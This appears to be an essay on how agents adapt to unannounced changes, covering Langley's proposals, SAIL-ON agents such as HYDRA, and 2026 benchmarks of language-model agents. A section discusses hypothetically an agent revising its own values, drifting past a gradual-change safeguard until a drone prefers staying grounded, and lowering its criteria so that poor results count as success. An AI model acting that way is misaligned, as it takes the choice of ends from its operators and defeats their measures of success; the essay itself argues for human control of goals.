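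Langley and Katz report that the early version of PUG likewise abandoned some goals in simulated delivery missions when side effects would have offset the benefits. The damaged drone could drop its unreachable sites in the same way. Even the runner might take up golf because he had always valued competition and company, and golf now offered more of both. Langley's case is stronger for a runner who valued nothing except winning races, since replanning would give him no reason to do anything else. A designer could add fallback values in advance, but might not foresee which ones the agent would need. The navy ship experiment does not address this problem, because McKenney and Ruml had assigned a cost to everything that mattered.

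### Measuring and limiting the change

Langley admits that an agent that sets its own criteria leaves evaluators with no external measure of success. They could track its values over time, but the agent might assign a high value to every situation. His problem statement has the same difficulty, because it requires the agent to revise its expertise so that performance becomes acceptable again. If the drone can decide that 60 points is acceptable, it can meet this requirement without learning anything, even if a better route would have earned 80. Evaluators could keep the original scoring, but they would then count every genuine change of values as a failure.

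Langley suggests a possible safeguard, which is to require that motives change gradually and forbid large arbitrary jumps. He thinks this might ensure reasonable behaviour if the environment changes slowly enough, though other constraints might be necessary. He does not test the idea, and small permitted changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose a drone values completing its mission at 100 and staying on the ground at 10, and no value may change by more than 1% a day. If the value of the mission falls by 1% every day and the value of staying on the ground rises by 1%, then after *n* days they are 100 × 0.99ⁿ and 10 × 1.01ⁿ. On day 116 they reach about 31.2 and 31.7, so the drone now prefers to stay on the ground, without ever having broken the rule. Random changes would partly cancel out, but an agent that finds its situation more satisfactory after each revision has a reason to keep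 changing its motives in the same direction.

A limit on the total change would prevent this. If no value could move more than 20% from its starting point, the mission's value would stay at 80 or above and the ground's at 12 or below. But the same limit would stop the runner from giving up racing for golf, which is the kind of change Langley wants to allow. Gradual change also fits poorly with open-world learning, where the environment changes suddenly. After a knee injury, an agent that could change its values by only 1% a day could spend months pursuing something it can no longer achieve.

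### Who should set the goals

The alternative is for people to keep control of the goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which humans give an AI system an end goal and constraints, and the system finds the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot specify every turn, and the car has no time to consult anyone before it avoids a crash. Even this much autonomy reduces human control and creates risks, according to the paper. An agent that revised its motives would also take over the choice of ends, which this arrangement leaves to people. They would then lose the standard for judging whether something had gone wrong. It is safer for the damaged drone to report that four sites are out of range and let its operators choose a new mission. An agent out of contact would need some fallback, but its operators could set that before it left.

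Langley's earlier work is closer to this position than his 2022 paper suggests. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) wrote that intelligent agents must convince people that they share human aims before society will widely accept them. He asked for agents that follow society's norms as far as possible and can explain their actions in terms of those norms, which he called justified agency. Norms can conflict, as when a driver speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and afterwards explains that saving a life took priority. Langley required the agent to record the options it considered and its reasons for choosing among them, and would not accept a plausible story made up afterwards. He conjectured that an agent able to explain itself and follow norms would need no further mechanisms to justify its actions, and he proposed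 experiments to test this.

In 2019 Langley suggested encoding norms much like goals, with numerical values that allow trade-offs. If an agent may revise the values of its goals, it could also revise those of its norms, which his 2022 paper does not exempt. The agent could then truthfully explain that it broke a norm because it no longer valued that norm. Langley's preference for readable knowledge partly addresses this problem. If a PUG agent changed its penalty for hitting an obstacle from −20 to −2, a person could see the change in a single line of its motives and reject it, provided the agent had to ask first.

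## How well agents adapt when the environment changes unannounced

Langley proposed a single graph, the novelty response curve, to show how an agent copes with change. It plots performance over time and marks when the experimenter changes the environment. If the agent can learn, its performance falls after each change and then recovers, which gives the curve a scalloped shape. Langley wanted averages over tens of runs, with changes at random times so that the agent could not anticipate them. The dips then occur at different times in each run, and stretching the runs to line them up would hide how quickly the agent adapts. He therefore suggested separately measuring how long the agent takes to detect a change and how fast it improves afterwards.

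He also hypothesized that agents recover more easily from changes to structures, such as a new category of object, than from changes to processes, such as a new way for objects to interact. His other hypothesis was that global changes hurt performance more than local ones, but agents recover from them faster. In their 2025 overview, Holder and colleagues report no test of either hypothesis. They leave to future research the question of what makes a novelty hard, although one SAIL-ON experiment provides indirect evidence.

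### Hidden changes and a baseline agent

Researchers had often tested agents on novelties they had invented themselves, so the agents' designers knew what to expect. SAIL-ON put a firewall between the ten teams that designed agents and the six that evaluated them. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military one. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds and a Minecraft-like game.

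Each trial began with familiar tasks. At some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling the agent. They gave the same tasks to a baseline agent, a strong player with no means of handling novelty. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent reported the novelty after it arrived and raised no false alarm before. Two ratios measured how well the agent then performed:

- Novelty reaction performance (NRP) = the agent's performance after the change ÷ the baseline's performance before it.
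- Performance task improvement (PTI) = the agent's performance after the change ÷ the sum of the agent's and the baseline's performance after it. A PTI of 0.5 means that the agent did no better than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it. One agent detects the change and wins 60% of the later games overall, as its win rate rises from 30% to 75%. A second, resilient agent never reports a change but wins 72% throughout, because its strategy hardly depends on what changed.

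| Invented figures | Trials correctly detected | Wins after the change | NRP | PTI | PTI, first tenth | PTI, last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 90% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Resilient agent | 0% | 72% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The resilient agent scores better overall without detecting anything. Only the comparison between the first and last tenths of the games shows that the other agent learned. NRP can also make a mediocre agent look better than it is. An agent that won 60% of games both before and after the change would score 0.75 too. SAIL-ON's evaluators therefore expected an agent to match the baseline before the change.

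### HYDRA and other SAIL-ON agents

HYDRA came closest to Langley's idea of local repair. It plans with an explicit model of the environment, written as separate actions, events and processes. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) explains how HYDRA checks and repairs that model. After each episode, HYDRA simulates its plan and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. Its inconsistency score is Σ γⁱ × (distance between the observed and predicted states at step *i*), where γ is between 0 and 1, so early steps count more. If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for changes to the model that would bring the score below it, with a preference for small repairs.

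*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* reports a test on a three-dimensional version of CartPole in which the cart became ten times heavier after seven episodes. HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error, fell to about 20% and needed 300 episodes to reach about 40%. One of HYDRA's repairs changed the cart's mass in its model from 1 to 10 and left everything else the same. The remaining inconsistency was 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. The search for a repair took 1.34 seconds on average when HYDRA could alter only one quantity per repair, compared with 19 seconds when it was unrestricted.

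These results support Langley's argument for repair over relearning, but under favourable conditions. HYDRA's developers chose changes that they expected it to handle. They also picked by hand the quantities it could adjust, including the cart's mass, and the size of each adjustment. The experiment therefore shows how fast an agent can find the right value when its designers have already specified which quantities to adjust, which is easier than handling a change that nobody foresaw.

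HYDRA was also resilient. When the developers raised gravity from 9.81 to 20 metres per second squared, it performed well without attempting any repair. At 40 it attempted one repair in 30% of trials. At 80 nothing could keep the pole up, but HYDRA kept revising its model.

A repair can evidently make an agent's model more useful without fully identifying what changed in the environment. In a separate CartPole test by Piotrowski and colleagues, each novelty altered two quantities, such as pole length and gravity, and the agent recovered in about 20 episodes. Both of the example repairs they give change only one quantity, though a later repair may have corrected the other.

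Other SAIL-ON agents combined similar parts differently. Coltrane looked for the smallest change to its internal model that would explain its observations, then searched for better ways to plan with the new model. Its developers demonstrated it on Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes the Tufts University architecture, which adds computer vision to the combination of planning and reinforcement learning mentioned earlier. When a prediction fails, the agent either explores at once or finishes its task first, depending on how much the failure matters. A separate team tested it on concealed novelties in a Minecraft-like world, and it completed tasks despite a variety of them.

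### A comparison with people

*NovPhy* compared 11 agents with 47 people on Angry Birds tasks. The people were not experienced players, and each trial gave them only one to four normal tasks before four novel ones. They correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, after an average of 1.07 novel tasks (the best possible is 1). The experimenters told the seven learning agents when the change came. Of the agents that had to detect it themselves, the best was Datalab, which correctly did so in about 45% of trials.

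People also adapted better in nearly every case. With gravity inverted, they passed 92% of their last two tasks, while no agent passed more than 3% of its last 20. The exception was a novelty that made some objects magnetic. Two learning agents passed 75% and 72% of their later tasks, compared with 69% for people, but the agents had 40 novel tasks to learn from.

The human results fit Langley's first hypothesis. People passed 95% of the later tasks when an object had a new colour, which is a change to a structure, and 69% when objects became magnetic, which is a change to a process. But the magnetic tasks also required more precise shots, which could explain the difference. Inverted gravity counts against the second hypothesis, since it is a global change and the agents did not recover at all. They relied on a supplied trajectory planner that assumed normal gravity and that they could not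 alter, so the extra data produced by a global change did not help them.

### Does an agent need to detect and diagnose?

In SAIL-ON, how well an agent performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. The ability to characterize a novelty, or work out what had changed, did not significantly help agents adapt. These two lessons, from an account Langley co-wrote, are awkward for him because he had listed monitoring and diagnosis among the abilities that appear necessary.

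Goel and colleagues use an example to show that an agent does not always need to detect novelty to adapt to it. A self-driving car that has no concept of a ferry finds the bridge on its route closed. If a marked detour leads straight onto the ferry, the car can cross the river without recognising anything new, but if there is only a sign suggesting the ferry, it has to work out what a ferry is.

The lesson about characterization is less damaging to Langley's account. In the final phase of SAIL-ON, agents had to describe novelties using the programme's eight official types. HYDRA could not work out how to respond to a heavier cart from the type of novelty alone, but it could if it knew that the mass had risen by 9. It finds this out by testing candidate repairs against its observations, which is diagnosis in Langley's sense whether or not HYDRA can also name the type. SAIL-ON's results therefore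 count against making every agent detect and classify a change before it responds, but they do not show that an agent can repair its knowledge without finding out which part is wrong.

### Language-model agents with a broken assumption

By 2026 researchers were asking similar questions about agents built on large language models, which nobody had designed for open-world learning. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Langley's paper and studies agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Its system, AGNI, has GPT-5.5 solve a task, then looks for assumptions that the successful solution relies on but the instructions never mention. AGNI changes the environment to make one of those assumptions false. For example, if the solution saves a file in a folder, AGNI may make that folder read-only. The agent gets the same instructions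 and no warning of the change.

AGNI kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once. The researchers then gave seven models five attempts at each task. These are the results on 140 pairs of tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals:

| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Drop in points |
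|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

The average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on one harder collection and from 56.2% to 39.8% on another. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of Kimi-2.6 but ended almost 13 points behind it.

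The old solution always fails on the changed tasks, so these drops show the effect of a change that matters, but not how often such changes occur in ordinary use. The task selection favours GPT-5.5, because AGNI discarded every task that GPT-5.5 never solved. The design nearly rules out resilience as an explanation for success. The seven models succeeded by bypassing the change in at most 2.7% of attempts, so a high score on the changed tasks mostly reflects adaptation.

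When the instructions described exactly what had changed but gave no advice on how to respond, the models regained an average of 71.7% of their lost performance. This result supports Langley's emphasis on diagnosis more strongly than SAIL-ON did. However, the figure somewhat overstates the value of diagnosis, because an agent that knows about the change from the start also avoids wasting effort on the old plan.

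An analysis of each attempt, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed that something was different about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. GPT-5.5 is also better at the original tasks, so its better diagnosis may partly reflect general ability.

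Training on changed environments helped too. Ordinary reinforcement learning on terminal tasks raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When the researchers replaced half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, success on unseen changed tasks reached 29.5%. It rose to 37.9% when they also trained the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for certain patterns of labels added less than one point at best, and one lowered the score to 25.1%. Designers can therefore prepare an agent for changes without listing every one in advance, although AGNI generated the changes used in both training and testing.

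### A hidden rule that changes

A read-only folder is new to the task but familiar to a model trained on a vast amount of text about computers. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less opportunity to rely on such knowledge. The agent sees cases described by numbers, in settings such as finance or healthcare, and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and the agent can invent test cases, called probes, to investigate it. Partway through, without warning, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

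The main score, calibrated accuracy, is 0% for random choices and 100% for perfect ones. Of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.25%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.87%. A second score, for correctly identifying what had changed in the rule, was 63.68% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 47.56% for GPT-6 Sol and 9.96% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, agents described the rule identically before and after it changed. They were better at noticing a new factor than the reversal of a familiar one.

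Removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average. Models that never learned the first rule, and so had little accuracy to lose, lower this average. The six models that did learn something lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, and by the end of the episode they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

When Wang and colleagues forced agents to probe more, accuracy fell by 2 points on average, but keeping past cases and their results in view raised it by 9.4. The researchers suspect that agents choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly. Langley's underwater vehicle had the same problem when it needed to turn south more than it needed to keep traveling north.

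Newer models have appeared since both studies, so the scores are not a limit on what language-model agents can do. They already contradict part of Langley's argument, that expertise learned from large training sets could not deal with situations it did not fit. GPT-5.5 completed about three-quarters of the changed terminal tasks, though it could learn of each change only from a few command results. Broad training may have supplied the inductive bias that Langley expected to come from an agent's architecture. The partial recoveries in *AdaExploreBench* suggest that broad training helps less when the agent must discover an arbitrary new rule.

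### Resilience, recovery and lasting repair

These experiments measure different kinds of robustness that a success rate can fail to distinguish. Suppose an agent saves a report in the same folder every day, and on Monday the folder becomes read-only. A resilient agent already saves its reports elsewhere, so the change doesn't affect it. An agent capable of recovery needs six extra commands to find the problem and choose another folder, and has to do the same again the next day. An agent capable of lasting repair also needs the six commands on Monday, but it remembers what it learned.

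| Invented figures | Extra commands on Monday | On Tuesday | On Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lasting repair | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents deliver every report, so a test that records only success would give each of them 100%.

Langley asked for lasting repair because he assumed that changes in the environment persist. AGNI's tests measure only recovery, since nothing the agent discovers carries over from one attempt to the next. *AdaExploreBench* comes closer to testing lasting repair because the new rule governs many later cases, but only until the episode ends. HYDRA wrote its repair into its model and used it in later episodes, until its developers reset it for the next trial. Extra training changed Qwen3-8B permanently, but people carried out that training, not the model itself.

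A language-model agent could make lasting repairs by keeping notes between tasks, which would count as expertise in Langley's broad sense. An experimenter could test this by introducing the same change in several separate tasks and measuring whether it disrupted the agent less each time. A correct diagnosis would matter more when the agent keeps notes than it does within a single task. If the agent wrongly concludes on Monday that the disk is full, it can still save its report on another disk. But if it records that explanation, it may delete files on Tuesday to make room.
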